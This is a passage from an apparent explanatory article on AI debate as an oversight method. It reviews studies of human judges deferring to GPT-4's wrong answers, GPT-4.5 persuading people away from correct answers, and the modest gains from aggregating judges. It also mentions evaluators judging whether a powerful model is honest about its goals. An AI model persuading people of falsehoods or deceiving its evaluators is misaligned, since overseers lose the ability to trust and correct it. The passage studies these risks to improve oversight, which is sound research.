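Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That gain in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis, though it is what one would hope for from debate, since an opposing argument is most useful when the first adviser is wrong.

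The researchers also measured numeracy and cognitive reflection. Neither significantly predicted how far people moved towards the model's answer.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4, but these did not help. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

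Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have found support for one of the model's claims and taken it as support for the whole answer. But websites may also mislead non-experts on the same questions that misled GPT-4. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some participants to research the questions without seeing the model's answer.

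Ten people recruited separately to work without AI help averaged 73%, about the same as the assisted groups, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. Their standard deviation was 12 points. In the assisted groups it was 4 to 6, no more than luck alone would produce on 48 questions. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the same AI answer may have made good and bad judges perform alike.

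People may also struggle to learn from experience that a model is unreliable. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer in four conversations, then tried to talk people out of the correct answer they were surest of. It succeeded 21% of the time when people had learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% when they had not. People supervising a model that knows more than they do often won't learn the right answer either. A debate doesn't tell them the answer, but it lets the opposing side point out errors.

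### Why results from one-sided persuasion may not carry over

Some traits that predict persuasion by a single model, such as trust in AI, should matter less in a debate. People who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to give up a conspiracy theory after talking to GPT-4 Turbo. But a judge who trusts AI has equal reason to believe both debaters, so this trust should not give either side an advantage.

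Other traits could matter more in a debate than in one-sided persuasion. In the earlier invented example, people with a high need for cognition were about as easy to persuade as others on average, but the quality of the argument mattered much more to them. If the true side had the strong argument and the false side had the weak one, they would move 11 points towards the truth, while the others would move only 2. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. This resistance would help in a debate only if they resisted false arguments more than true ones.

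Judges also aim to reach a correct verdict, while most participants in persuasion experiments just give their opinion. A developer can pay judges for correct verdicts, which should encourage them to look for errors on both sides. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, however, later participants received $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in the model's wrong answers.

Judges also have no stake in many questions. Someone who is wrong about the history of supersonic aircraft can change their mind without feeling disloyal to a party or losing face, so partisans' resistance to opposing arguments may be a poor guide to how that person will judge. But when people supervise AI, they may have a stake in some of the questions they judge. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals. The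 evaluator may already believe the model is generally reliable, and may work for an institution that would welcome a favourable verdict.

Unlike a campaign, which has to persuade the voters it has, a developer can choose its judges and ask several of them to judge the same debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, combining the human judges' verdicts raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. The judges were right about 61% of the time individually, 62.5% of the time by majority vote, and 65.3% of the time when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Voting should help most when judges have different false beliefs, because their errors can then cancel out. If most judges share a false belief, a majority vote will tend to repeat the error.
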